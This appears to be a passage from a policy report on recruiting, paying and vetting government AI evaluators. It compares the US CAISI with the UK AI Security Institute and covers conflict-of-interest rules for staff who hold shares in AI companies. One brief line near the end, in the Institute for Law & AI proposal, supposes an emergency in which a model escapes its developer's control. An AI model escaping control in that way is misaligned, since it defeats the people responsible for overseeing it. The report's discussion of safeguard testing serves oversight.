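The share of the pay gap that a higher salary closes is a poor guide to how many people it would attract. Nobody who joins CAISSI expects to match company pay. A researcher with a mortgage and two children in San Francisco might turn down $197,000 but accept $250,000, even though she would still be giving up half her income. Higher pay probably matters most to people like her, who want the job but cannot quite afford to take it. It would do little to attract people who would need $1 million to move, and a pay authority designed to recruit them would waste money on everyone else.

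Matching the companies' pay would be very expensive in any case. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), keeping hundreds of specialists on competitive salaries would cost more than federal budgets could cover. Even 30 testers earning $500,000 a year would cost $15 million in pay alone, as much as CAISI's entire yearly budget, including its temporary loan.

### How AISI won more freedom to hire

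British civil-service law normally requires fair and open competition for jobs, as American law does. In 2024 AISI told the Civil Service Commission, the regulator that enforces this rule, that it was trying to hire people who were used to starting a job about a week after applying.

The law lets the Civil Service Commission exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. A department usually has to request approval for each senior person it wants to appoint this way. *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (Civil Service Commission, 2026) describes a new arrangement for AISI, called a class approval. AISI first had to make a case that the work was urgent and that it could not find the skills elsewhere in government. The Commission then set conditions on the kinds of job and on how AISI would assess candidates,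 including several technical and behavioral interviews. Within those conditions, AISI could choose people without asking again. AISI reported its appointments to the Commission, which allowed a small number at first and more as it became satisfied with the process.

This arrangement is better than section 209(f) because AISI had to satisfy a regulator before it could make more appointments. HHS also wrote conditions for its appointments, but no outside body routinely checked whether managers met them. Still, the Commission was describing its own success, and it published no figures on how quickly AISI filled jobs or how well the new staff performed.

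The Commission also publishes the names of the most senior appointees every six months. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) covers the middle of 2025 and lists 15 people at AISI, all approved for 24 months. They included the heads of testing and alignment, as well as research engineers and software engineers whose salary or grade matched that of directors elsewhere in the civil service. The public can look up most of the people AISI has hired at this level without open competition, which nobody could do with HHS's Title 42 scientists.

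None of this covered pay. AISI's higher salaries come from the technical allowance. It pays its researchers outside the government's standard framework for digital and data jobs because, it says, the work needs deep expertise in advanced AI. So Britain relaxed its hiring and pay rules separately. A US law could do the same, and CAISI already has much of the hiring freedom through direct-hire authority.

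### Who joined AISI, and who left

In 2023 the government taskforce that became AISI had 14 researchers, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. By June 2026 AISI had more than 100 technical staff and about 200 staff in total, according to the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, a notice for its top job. Another notice three months earlier gave a total of around 250. The two notices may have counted staff differently, so the difference isn't good evidence that AISI shrank.

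The press figure of roughly 100 employees therefore seems to cover only technical staff. Transformer reported that AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI. If that comparison included all of AISI's staff, CAISI may have more than 30 people, though its budget could not pay for many more.

Several of AISI's early leaders came from the companies it tests. Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance team, took "a big pay cut" to become chief technology officer in October 2023, according to TIME's *Jade Leung*. Geoffrey Irving left DeepMind to become a research director and later chief scientist. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American computer scientist, joined AISI after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco, and now leads a team that attacks models' safeguards. Many of his colleagues gave up pay packages worth millions of dollars, The Star reported, and some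 called their time there a government "tour of duty".

By the autumn of 2026, several of these leaders had left or stepped back. Irving left for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a nonprofit research organization. Leung gave up her full-time roles at the end of September because of "personal circumstances" but stayed on as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The AI Security Institute's *Careers* lists Yarin Gal, a professor who had been a research director, as a former leader. AISI had an interim director in May and two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, by the end of November, when they wrote to the prime minister.

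Irving and Leung did not mention money, but people rarely do when they announce that they are leaving a job. AISI doesn't seem to publish a turnover rate, and three or four prominent departures are weak evidence of what it is. Some turnover is also expected because some appointments are fixed-term. People who joined for 24 months in the spring of 2025 will finish their terms in the spring of 2027, and AISI will have to replace them or find a way to keep them. That will be harder if its best-known recruiters have left by then. In its October 2026 job listings, AISI was inviting interest from possible research directors.

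### Is AISI evidence for paying more?

AISI, which people often cite when arguing for higher government pay for AI researchers, pays far more than the British civil service normally would and has built a much larger technical team than CAISI. But its top technical salary is within a few thousand dollars of CAISI's ceiling. If AISI's success came from its salaries, CAISI should have been able to copy it under the General Schedule.

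Judging pay against the local market makes some sense, because AI companies in London probably pay less than those in San Francisco, so the same salary may leave a smaller gap. But many of AISI's recruits could have worked in either city, and Davies gave up San Francisco pay.

AISI had other advantages that CAISSI lacked:

- **Money.** AISI gets £66 million a year, about $89 million, according to AI Security Institute's *About*. CAISSI's annual appropriation is $10 million.
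- **Computing power.** AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of government computing resources.
- **Foreign staff.** AISI can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas. CAISSI employs only US citizens.
- **Recruiters.** AISI has its own team that looks for researchers at AI companies and persuades them to apply.

The nationality rule may matter as much as pay, since a large share of leading AI researchers in the United States were born abroad. If a new law gave CAISI both higher salaries and Title 42's exemption for noncitizens, the exemption might help more, provided the security rules allowed noncitizens to do the work.

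AISI also had steady political support. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (January 2025) suggested that its main selling point might turn out to be stability, away from both company pressures and the uncertainty of Trump's Washington. Weeks later, CAISI's predecessor nearly lost most of its staff. A researcher comparing the two bodies since then would have had good reasons to choose London at the same salary.

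With so many differences, it is impossible to tell how much of AISI's growth came from its pay. A good test would compare offers AISI made before and after a pay increase, but it has paid salaries in roughly this range from the start. Its experience shows only that a government body with plenty of money and interesting work can hire strong technical staff on up to $195,000. AISI has never offered its researchers $250,000 or $400,000, so there is no way to tell from its hiring whether salaries that high would bring in better people.

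The EU AI Office's hiring also leaves it unclear how much salaries matter. The office had hired more than 100 people by 2025 on pay that is mostly lower than AISI's, but many of them are lawyers and policy officials, for whom EU pay is quite competitive, and the total doesn't show how many came from the leading AI companies. The office also has legal power that AISI and CAISI lack. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand information from companies, evaluate their models, and fine those that break the rules. Some researchers would take lower pay for that power, though others would see a regulator's job as mostly paperwork.

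### What public work can offer instead

NIH never matched the pay of private medicine. In 2012 HHS's usual limit on total pay was 64% of what a medical school might pay an associate professor of radiology, while CAISI's ceiling is 39% of a $500,000 pay package at an AI company. NIH could make up for some of the difference with its laboratories, research hospital and reputation, and doctors who joined could do research that few other places would support.

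An AI evaluation body finds this offer harder to make because the companies own the best equipment. The British taskforce recognised this early and aimed to give government researchers the same resources they would find at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI, according to the *Frontier AI Taskforce first progress report*. AISI has a large computing budget for a government body, but it cannot train models on the scale that those companies do, and companies do not tell its researchers how they build their leading models.

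AISI's staff test unreleased models from several companies, so they can learn whether a weakness is one company's mistake or common to all of them. A safety researcher at OpenAI can study OpenAI's unreleased models in depth but will hardly ever see Anthropic's or Google's. In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States to test Anthropic's Mythos before release, and it published its findings six days after the company announced the model. For the right person, the appeal of this work is a bit like that of working at NIH's research hospital, which sees patients with rare diseases from all over the country.

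But NIH owned its hospital, while AISI depends on AI companies for access to their models. In 2023 the British government asked the companies for their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and dropped the request when they objected. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. If companies routinely withheld their models, researchers would lose one of the best reasons to accept AISI's salary.

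In *Reflections on AISI*, which he published as he left the institute in 2026, Irving wrote that he had thought leaving DeepMind would mean giving up technical safety research to advise on policy. He came to think he had been wrong. Some research needs a company's deep access to its newest models, he wrote, but safety teams at companies tend to pursue a fairly narrow range of ideas, and researchers outside can try others. He called AISI his favorite job so far.

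He also valued the influence. Within days of arriving, he was helping to get the technical wording right in the commitments AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, and he later saw research shape other government decisions. Leung gave a similar reason for taking a pay cut. She wanted a body that represents the public to make decisions about AI, and thought it had to be outside the companies.

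These accounts come from people who took the job, liked it and still had ties to AISI when they spoke about it. Irving was also openly trying to recruit his successor. People who considered AISI but stayed at their companies could tell us the most about pay, but nobody seems to have surveyed them. There doesn't seem to be a published survey of AISI's staff about pay either. Still, Irving's essay gives little reason to think that a higher salary was what he most needed from the government.

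CAISSI could make some of the same offer, and in one way it is better placed than AISI, because most of the leading companies are American. But it can no longer list the chance to publish among its attractions, as AISI still does. Letting CAISSI's staff publish again would cost nothing in salaries and might well do more for recruitment than paying them an extra $50,000 each.

### Colleagues on lower pay

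High pay for one group of staff can cause trouble with the others. In spring 2026 AISI advertised for a deputy director to run its recruitment, finance, security and most of its other operations. The job paid £81,000 to £117,800, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*. A Level 6 researcher earns more than the top of that range. In June AISI advertised for a director with overall responsibility for the organization, with pay starting at £100,000, so a new director could earn less than a Level 5 researcher.

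Differences like these could hurt AISI's work. A test result is not much use until somebody explains it to ministers, and the policy staff who do this get no technical allowance. If two colleagues have the same base salary of £74,605 and one gets another £70,395, the other may reasonably feel undervalued and leave. Managers may also start to describe ordinary jobs as technical to pay people more. Something similar happened at HHS when it hired nurses as special consultants.

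The pay gap can affect other parts of government too. In June 2025 the prime minister's office was offering developers and data scientists up to £200,000, according to Sifted's *UK government offers £200k salaries to top tech talent* (2025). That is £55,000 more than AISI's top technical level. AISI's allowance was meant to help it compete with companies for staff, but AISI may now also have to compete with other parts of government.

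Defenders of higher pay reply that the companies created this inequality, and a government can only choose whether to employ the researchers. A policy adviser gains nothing if AISI refuses to pay a researcher £135,000 and the job stays empty. Public hospitals have long paid surgeons more than administrators, and most people accept this because they can see the reason. I find this argument convincing for a small group with plainly scarce skills, but less so as the group grows. There is no good evidence yet on how AISI's lower-paid staff feel about the difference.

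How a government sets the higher pay probably affects whether colleagues accept it. AISI publishes its five pay levels in its job notices, so civil servants there can look up what a Level 6 researcher earns, even if they dislike it. The levels apply to everyone doing the same kind of work. At HHS, managers set many Title 42 salaries person by person, often without recording an adequate reason.

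## Conflicts of interest when evaluators come from AI companies

AI companies often pay researchers partly in shares, which makes them expensive to hire and creates a legal problem when they start work for the government. The NIH scandal mostly involved consulting fees, and a scientist could end a consulting contract with a letter. Someone leaving an AI company may own shares worth ten years of a government salary and be unable to sell them soon.

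A fixed payment from a former employer causes much less trouble than shares, whose owner gains or loses with the company. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) gives the example of an EPA engineer who used to work for Waste Management, a large rubbish company, and will get a pension of $500 a month from it at age 62. The conflict-of-interest law lets him check whether the company follows the hazardous waste rules, because his findings are unlikely to affect his pension. He must still consider whether people would doubt his impartiality.

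NIH scientists who consulted for a drug company could often find research unrelated to that company. AI evaluators would find this harder, because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models and the evaluators test most of them. The companies compete for the same customers, so a bad result for one may help the others. Google and Amazon also own large stakes in Anthropic, so someone who holds Google shares has a small financial interest in how Anthropic's models perform.

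### Which tests create a conflict

The conflict rule in section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code requires a direct and predictable effect, of any size, on an official's finances. Fedweek reported that the Office of Government Ethics has reminded agencies to consider the effect on the company, even if its share price is unlikely to move. An evaluator therefore can't defend herself by showing that her shares kept their value, which would be difficult anyway for a private company with no daily share price.

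A test of her former employer's model would usually meet this standard, but it is less clear whether a test of a competitor's model would. The regulation requires a close causal link between the government's action and the effect on her finances, and a real possibility that the effect will happen. If two companies were bidding for one contract and the test would decide the winner, a shareholder in either company would have a conflict. If the test was one of many and officials might not act on it, the link to a competitor's profits could be too speculative. An agency lawyer would probably have to decide each case, and a cautious one would keep her off the test.

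Work that affects several companies can also count as a "particular matter". The regulation gives the example of a rule that applies only to meat-packing plants, which qualifies because it focuses on a small and identifiable group of businesses. By the same reasoning, an evaluator who owns stock in a leading AI developer might not be allowed to help write a testing standard that applies only to the leading developers. The evaluator could probably still do general research on how to measure a model's abilities.

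### One researcher's shares

Suppose a researcher leaves a private AI company for CAISI, where her team tests models from six developers, including her old employer. She owns $2 million of vested shares, which she keeps when she leaves. She also has $1 million of unvested restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that she will receive only if she stays at the company long enough.

An evaluator normally loses her unvested stock units when she resigns from an AI company. According to OGE's *Conflicts of Interest Considerations* (2024), units create a potential conflict from the day an employee receives them until the employee forfeits them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in 2026 over safety concerns, left two months before his equity would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower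 gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He was not joining the government, but an evaluator in his position would have had no company shares to sell.

Her employer might offer to vest the units early so she loses nothing. This could violate section 209 of Title 18, which is unrelated to the Title 42 clauses and bars outsiders from paying federal employees for their government work. An ethics official would check whether the company also vests units early for people who leave for other jobs. If it does not, early vesting worth more than $10,000 could bar her for two years, most of a three-year appointment at CAISSI, from matters in which the company is a party.

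Some private companies grant stock units that fully vest only when the company is sold or goes public. An evaluator who keeps such units after resigning from the company has a conflict of interest that she can't yet resolve by selling them.

The table shows how the rules treat different holdings.

| What she holds | Does it create a conflict? |
|---|---|
| Unvested units that she loses on leaving | No, once she has lost them |
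| Units or options that she keeps | Yes, at any value |
| Shares in a private company | Yes, at any value |
| Listed shares worth $15,000 or less | Usually exempt |
| Listed shares worth more than $15,000 | Yes, if the company is a party |

OGE's *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised the limit from $5,000 to $15,000. They also added an exemption for some matters that affect a company without involving it as a party, which could help an evaluator who tests a competitor of that company. Both exemptions cover only publicly traded securities, so even $500 of shares in a private AI company would create a conflict when $14,000 of Google shares might not.

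### Her four ways out

An evaluator hired from an AI company could recuse herself from tests of her former employer's models, and perhaps of its competitors' models. She would give up nothing, but CAISI could not use her knowledge of her former employer's models in those tests, and that knowledge may be why it hired her.

An evaluator who owns shares in an AI company could sell them. Private companies often restrict sales to outsiders, so she may have to wait for the company to organize a sale and stay out of tests involving the company until then. Similarly, under an agency ethics rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, officials who get extra time to sell remain subject to the disqualification rules until they do.

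She should ask OGE for a certificate of divestiture, which she must have before she sells. Suppose her shares were worth $200,000 when she received them and she paid income tax on that amount. Her gain is $1.8 million, and federal capital gains tax at 20% would be $360,000. If she has the certificate and puts the proceeds into Treasury bonds or diversified funds within 60 days, she pays the tax only when she sells those. Special government employees, who serve part-time or for short periods, can't get a certificate.

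The agency could give her a waiver. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, officials consider how much discretion the job involves, how sensitive the matter is, how badly the government needs the person, and how large the holding is relative to the person's other assets. Several of these factors would probably count against her, because a tester's work is largely judgment and most of her wealth is in one company.

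Or she could **give the shares away**, which few people will do with their whole savings, though some AI researchers have promised to donate much of their equity. A promise doesn't help, because she owns the shares until she transfers them. If she then sits on the board of the charity that receives them, section 208 treats its financial interests as hers. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, moved a stake worth about $500 million to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). An evaluator who did this with her own shares and stayed off the charity's board would probably satisfy the law, though she might still want the shares to gain value for the charity's sake.

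### After the sale, and after the job

The Office of Government Ethics' impartiality rule applies to an evaluator for a year after she leaves an AI company, even if she has sold all her financial interests in it. If the company is a party to a matter, such as a test of its models, and a reasonable person would question her fairness, she should not take part unless her agency authorizes it.

This rule gives the agency much more freedom than section 208 does. The agency can authorize her to take part because it needs her expertise, and she does not risk prosecution. That is a strong reason to prefer that she sell her stake rather than recuse herself. The agency could let her work on the company's models after a few months, with a second tester checking her results.

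If an evaluator's husband works for another AI company, his shares in it count as hers. If he earns only a salary there, section 208 bars her only from matters that would affect his job, pay or benefits, though the impartiality rule still applies. Few couples will benefit from this distinction, because AI companies pay so many people partly in shares.

Once the evaluator starts seeking her next job at a company, she must also stay out of matters that affect that company. According to guidance posted by AFSA (2024), the American diplomats' union, the restriction lasts until either side clearly rejects the idea, or until two months pass after an unsolicited application with no sign of interest. A reply such as "let's talk next year" does not end it. The six companies she tests are also her most likely employers, so a long job search could remove her from one evaluation after another.

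Section 207 of Title 18 permanently bars a former government evaluator from lobbying the government for someone else on a specific matter she worked on, such as a dispute over one evaluation. It does not stop her from taking a job at an AI company. A further one-year ban on most lobbying of an official's former agency applies to those with base pay of at least 86.5% of Level II of the Executive Schedule, or about $197,000 in 2026. That would include an evaluator on a Title 42 salary of $250,000 but not General Schedule staff, who are paid less than the threshold.

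### Recusal in a team of five

CAISSI has about 30 people in six teams, an average of five per team. In a hypothetical team of five, two people own Anthropic shares, one owns OpenAI shares, one has Google stock units and one has no equity in an AI company. If lawyers bar people only from testing models made by a company whose equity they hold, three can test an Anthropic model and four can test one from OpenAI or Google. If the lawyers also bar them from testing competitors' models, only the person with no equity can test any of these models.

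A team leader's shares cause the most trouble, because actively supervising a subordinate's work counts as taking part in it. Giving advice also counts, so a recused expert can't tell her colleagues in a meeting that they have used the wrong prompt, although she could help with peripheral tasks such as hiring.

The Institute for Law & AI suggests "ethical walls", which keep people with a conflict away from certain information and decisions. Law firms use these walls, but the firms have hundreds of lawyers and can put a client's files on another floor. A wall would be much harder to maintain in a team of five evaluators who share code and discuss every strange result. It is more practical in AISI, which is much larger than such a team.

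### What changes when a company goes public

Anthropic has considered an unusual plan for employee stock sales after it goes public, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public*. A public listing makes most of these problems easier to solve, because shares have a clear price and plenty of buyers, and small holdings can qualify for the exemption. But employees usually can't sell for the first few months after a listing, and a former employee may face the same limit.

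When an AI company goes public, evaluators who own its shares also face a new conflict, because they know test results before investors do. If an evaluator sells her shares a week before CAISI reports a serious flaw, she may have traded illegally on inside information. Even if she planned the sale months earlier, it will look improper. The safest course is to sell before she sees any results, or to set the sale dates in advance and stay out of the company's tests until she has finished selling.

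### The waivers for David Sacks

The best-known AI waivers of this period went to David Sacks, a policy adviser rather than an evaluator. He advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency while keeping his role at Craft Ventures, the investment firm he had co-founded. He was a special government employee, a category Congress created in 1962 for outside experts who expect to work no more than 130 days in a year. GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2016) explains that section 208 applies to these employees, but the ban on outside pay for government work does not.

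Sacks and his firm, Craft, sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of it his own, as Weiss (2025) reported in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*. He also sold holdings in Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. But he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public (2025).

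*David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* (Loizos, 2025) reports that the White House gave Sacks an ethics waiver for crypto in March 2025 and another for AI that June. Officials wrote that his remaining investments were "not so substantial" as to influence his service. A White House spokeswoman said he had addressed potential conflicts and called his insights "an invaluable asset" to the President's agenda. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, said the White House had issued "sham ethics waivers" without a rigorous or objective analysis.

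Outsiders could not settle this dispute because his public filings omitted the value of his remaining AI and crypto stakes and the dates of his sales, according to *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025). The White House was asking the public to accept, without seeing the numbers, that the stakes were small relative to his fortune, which may have been true. NIH once approved consulting contracts in a similar way, without knowing how much they paid.

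In September 2025 the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) released a letter asking whether he had exceeded his 130-day limit. He left the job in early 2026 for the President's council of science advisers, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

The ethics waivers given to Trump's AI and crypto czar are a poor model for evaluators. The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* quotes the March waiver, which covered matters "of general applicability", meaning policies for the whole crypto industry. Evaluators test products from named companies and would need a broader waiver. Comparing a holding with the person's total wealth also favors rich investors. An investor with $1 billion can describe a $5 million stake as minor, while a researcher with $300,000 in shares and little else can't, even though CAISI is more likely to need the researcher.

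### Moves between companies and institutes

In June 2023, Ian Hogarth, who had invested in many AI start-ups, became chair of the British taskforce that preceded AISI. The government said at the time that he had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building large AI models or safety tools for them. Recusal would have made little sense, since those companies were the main subject of his job. There doesn't seem to be a public account of what Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung did with any shares they had from DeepMind or OpenAI, so outsiders can't tell how well the British rules worked for them.

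Paul Christiano resigned as a trustee of the body that helps choose Anthropic's board when he joined the US institute in 2024. The trustees hold no Anthropic shares through the role, but section 208 also covers organizations in which an official serves as a trustee, so resigning was sensible.

People have also moved from government to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, later went to work for Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the institute had tested. Her move doesn't suggest misconduct, but evaluators who hope to work for a company next year have a reason to please it now, even if they sold all their shares when they joined the government. The job-search rule applies only once they contact the company or it contacts them. Forbidding staff to join AI companies, though, would make it hard to recruit anyone in mid-career.

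Officials can also treat a past job as a conflict in itself, as the White House reportedly did when it forced out CAISI's new director in April 2026.

### Funders and intellectual movements

In March 2024, VentureBeat reported, citing at least two anonymous sources, that NIST staff were threatening to resign over Christiano's appointment. Staff reportedly feared that his ties to effective altruism and longtermism could compromise the institute's objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it includes many people who fear an AI catastrophe. Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority.

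The Commerce Department appointed Christiano anyway, as head of AI safety (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). It defended the institute's new leaders as "the best in their fields", according to Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*. The evidence of a staff revolt was thin, and no wave of resignations seems to have followed. Christiano's two years in the job and his team's good reputation are evidence against the fear that his beliefs would ruin the institute's work. His beliefs could still have had a subtler influence on which dangers the team chose to test.

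Another dispute concerns who pays for AI policy research. Jason Matheny, the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, worked in the Biden White House in 2021 and 2022. He brought in Ben Buchanan from the center under the 1970 staff-exchange law, and Georgetown paid Buchanan's salary and billed the government for it. Between 2019 and 2021, the center had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main funders are Dustin Moskovitz and his wife. Moskovitz also invested heavily in Anthropic's first funding round.

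Republican Senator Ted Cruz of Texas argued in 2024 letters to federal agencies that AI staff on such exchanges might be shaping policy to benefit their organizations' funders. Critics could point out that Buchanan helped design the limits on chip exports to China that Anthropic later urged President Trump to keep. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that both Biden and Trump had used the law to hire AI experts. The newspaper acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them. Crozier (2026) made a related charge about organizations that warn the public of AI's dangers in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*.

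A shared policy preference is weak evidence that Moskovitz influenced Buchanan, because many people with no link to Anthropic also supported the chip limits. The legal case for a conflict of interest is also weak. In an example from the federal regulations, a university researcher may advise the government on a heart device even though its maker pays his university for separate work on kidney dialysis, because the government's decision will not affect the university's contract. He could not take part if he had to judge the dialysis device itself. Buchanan's connection to Anthropic, through a university center, a foundation and its donor, was much more distant than the researcher's connection to the device maker in either situation.

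Still, Cruz had identified a source of bias that financial disclosure would not reveal. If one foundation funds most of a small field, researchers may avoid conclusions that would disappoint it, even if no one tells them to. But people who wanted to work on AI safety had few other sources of funding for years, so a ban on staff with such ties would exclude many of the best candidates. It seems reasonable to ask evaluators to disclose recent grants and employers, but asking about their philosophical views would invite officials to select for the opposite views and would tell the public little about whether a test was sound. A better check would be to publish the methods and results so that someone with different beliefs can repeat the test.

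### Which safeguards would work here

Most of the safeguards that NIH and EPA adopted, or should have adopted, would be useful in AI evaluation, but some would deter far more recruits than others.

| Safeguard | What it would catch | Likely effect on recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics review before an offer | Shares, options and units | Small |
| Proof of sale by a deadline | Shares that an evaluator agreed to sell but kept | Small |
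| Reports that include values, whatever the pay plan | Large holdings that look like small ones | Moderate if public |
| Ban on consulting for AI companies | Outside fees | Small for full-time staff |
| Limit of $15,000 in any one company | Most large holdings | Large |

Reviewing financial holdings before making an offer would help recruits as well as the agency. A tester who reports her holdings only after starting, as at CAISI, may learn that she can't do the work she came for when she has already resigned from her company. The agency should also ask for proof that recruits have sold any stock they agreed to sell, since one EPA scientist kept stock for a year after agreeing to sell it.

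Disclosure rules for evaluators should focus on what they own in the companies they test. NIH's disclosure gap arose because public reporting was tied to the bottom of a pay scale, but an evaluator on ordinary pay can hold $2 million in shares. Publishing her exact wealth would expose her to unwanted attention. A public statement that she owns no shares in AI developers, or has recused herself from work on named companies, would give outsiders most of the information they need.

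The limit on holdings would do the most to protect the testers' credibility, but it would also deter recruits the most. An agency can make the limit stricter by banning its staff from owning certain shares, because the Code of Federal Regulations then removes the exemption for small holdings of those shares. A recruit can sell shares in a listed company within days, but she may be unable to sell shares in a private one, and a fixed deadline would then exclude her through no fault of her own. Recusal until she can first sell would be fairer, provided that the agency hires enough people without shares to cover for her.

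Even a recruit who can sell her equity in an AI company may refuse. If she thinks her $2 million stake will double in three years, selling it feels like giving up $2 million, even though she gets the market price and can defer the tax. Raising her salary from $197,200 to $275,000 would bring her only $233,400 more over the same period.

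## Proposals and alternatives for hiring AI evaluators

Congress has already given NIST a small hiring power that does much of what a Title 42 authority would do for AI testers. Since August 2022, 15 U.S.C. § 275 has let the Secretary of Commerce appoint "scientific, engineering, and professional personnel" to NIST despite "any other law relating to the appointment, number, classification, or compensation of employees". Their basic pay can be as high as the Vice President's official salary, roughly $290,000 in 2026. The General Schedule ceiling of $197,200 is therefore not an absolute limit for CAISI, although it does limit pay for the jobs CAISI has advertised.

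The power covers at most 15 people across NIST and expires on August 9, 2027. The law does not specify what happens then to people already appointed under it, so a researcher offered $280,000 in early 2027 could not tell from the law how long the salary would last.

NIST doesn't seem to publish how many of the 15 posts it has filled, or whether any are in CAISI. The center has advertised jobs using direct hire and ordinary pay, which suggests that it has made little use of these posts. From 2007 to 2010, NIST also had a larger but more temporary hiring power, under which Congress let it bring in up to 200 experts and consultants a year for urgent or short research projects.

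### The bills of 2026

Several bills would enlarge the NIST power or give CAISSI its own version. None of the hiring clauses in the table mentions Title 42.

| Law or proposal | Posts | Highest pay | Length of each job | Power ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current NIST law | 15 across NIST | Vice President's salary | No limit | August 2027 |
| Senate bill, February | 30 across NIST | Same | No limit | December 2035 |
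| House draft, early June: CAISI | No limit | Same | No limit | 3 years after enactment |
| House draft, early June: rest of NIST | No limit | Same | No limit | Never |
| House bill, mid-June | 15 at CAISI | Same | No limit | 5 years after enactment |
| House draft: Labor Department | 20 | GS-15 base pay, Vice President's salary in total | 24 months, plus up to 24 more | 4 years after enactment |

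The Senate bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, makes the smallest change. It changes "15" to "30" in the NIST law and moves the expiry date. Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced it.

The House draft is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It repeats the NIST clause for CAISI without the limit of 15, then removes the limit and the expiry date from the original clause. This would give NIST permanent power to hire any number of scientists, engineers and professionals at up to $290,000. It is the closest of the proposals to section 209(f), and its use could expand just as freely.

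Obernolte's later House bill, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), is more limited. The June 16 text lets the Secretary appoint "not more than 15 personnel" under the special clause. The new posts would all be at the center, and NIST would keep its existing 15 until August 2027. After that, the government would have the same number of these posts as it does now, but all of them would be in AI.

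The House Science Committee approved this bill unanimously on June 25. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the limit on technical experts, admitted that nobody yet knew the right number, and withdrew it. According to the committee's record of the session, the amendment would have let the center hire enough experts "to complete its obligations and mission". He also withdrew an amendment raising the center's authorized budget from $20 million a year to $100 million. Chairman Brian Babin supported a higher budget but wanted to settle the amount later.

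In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced another bill with four colleagues, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which went to two House committees. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the bill never mentions CAISI and gives nearly all the work to a new Under Secretary. It compares the bill unfavorably with the earlier draft, which offered $100 million a year and special pay. The post also lists Paul Christiano among the center's recent departures, so CAISI may have lost its best-known recruit as well as its director.

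None of these bills seems to have become law by early December 2026. Any that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and supporters would have to reintroduce them with seven months left before NIST's existing authority expires.

The draft's Labor Department clause is for people who forecast AI's effect on jobs rather than test models, but it is the most carefully written of the group. Each appointment is "for a period of not more than 24 months", and the Secretary of Labor can extend one only by certifying to Congress and the President that the person is still highly valuable. The draft authorizes $6 million over five fiscal years, or $60,000 a year for each of 20 posts, which is less than the starting salary of a GS-9 in Washington.

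### Proposals from outside Congress

Salvador and colleagues want Congress to create "Highly Qualified AI Experts". Agency heads or their chief AI officers could hire up to 20 of them outside the normal rules and pay them extra. They base the proposal on a 2003 Pentagon program for "Highly Qualified Experts", not on Title 42. Their discussion of hiring does not mention that NIST already has a similar power, which may suggest that this power is little known.

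Another proposal is to raise pay under existing law. OPM can approve annual bonuses of up to 50% of salary, twice what an agency can offer alone. It can also grant "critical position pay", which lets an agency exceed the usual limit on total pay for a job. These options would need OPM's approval but no vote in Congress, so they are worth trying first.

The Institute for Law & AI wants the government to be able to call in outside experts within days of an AI emergency, such as a model that escapes its developer's control or helps attackers on a large scale. It recommends a reserve corps of specialists who already have security clearances and train together. It also recommends that Congress create a new hiring authority for crisis work, or that the Office of Personnel Management create a special category of excepted-service jobs. The proposal's summary doesn't name Title 42 as a model.

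A reserve of evaluators could help CAISI when several companies release models in the same month, but it could not replace permanent evaluators, who have to build the tests, keep them current and remember the reasons for unusual results from the previous year.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund independent evaluators. It argues that AI safety claims still rest on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose. The clearinghouse would move more of the testing outside government, where evaluators could earn market salaries without a change to federal pay law. But some officials would still have to judge whether outside tests were sound, and they would need much the same skills as the people who ran them.

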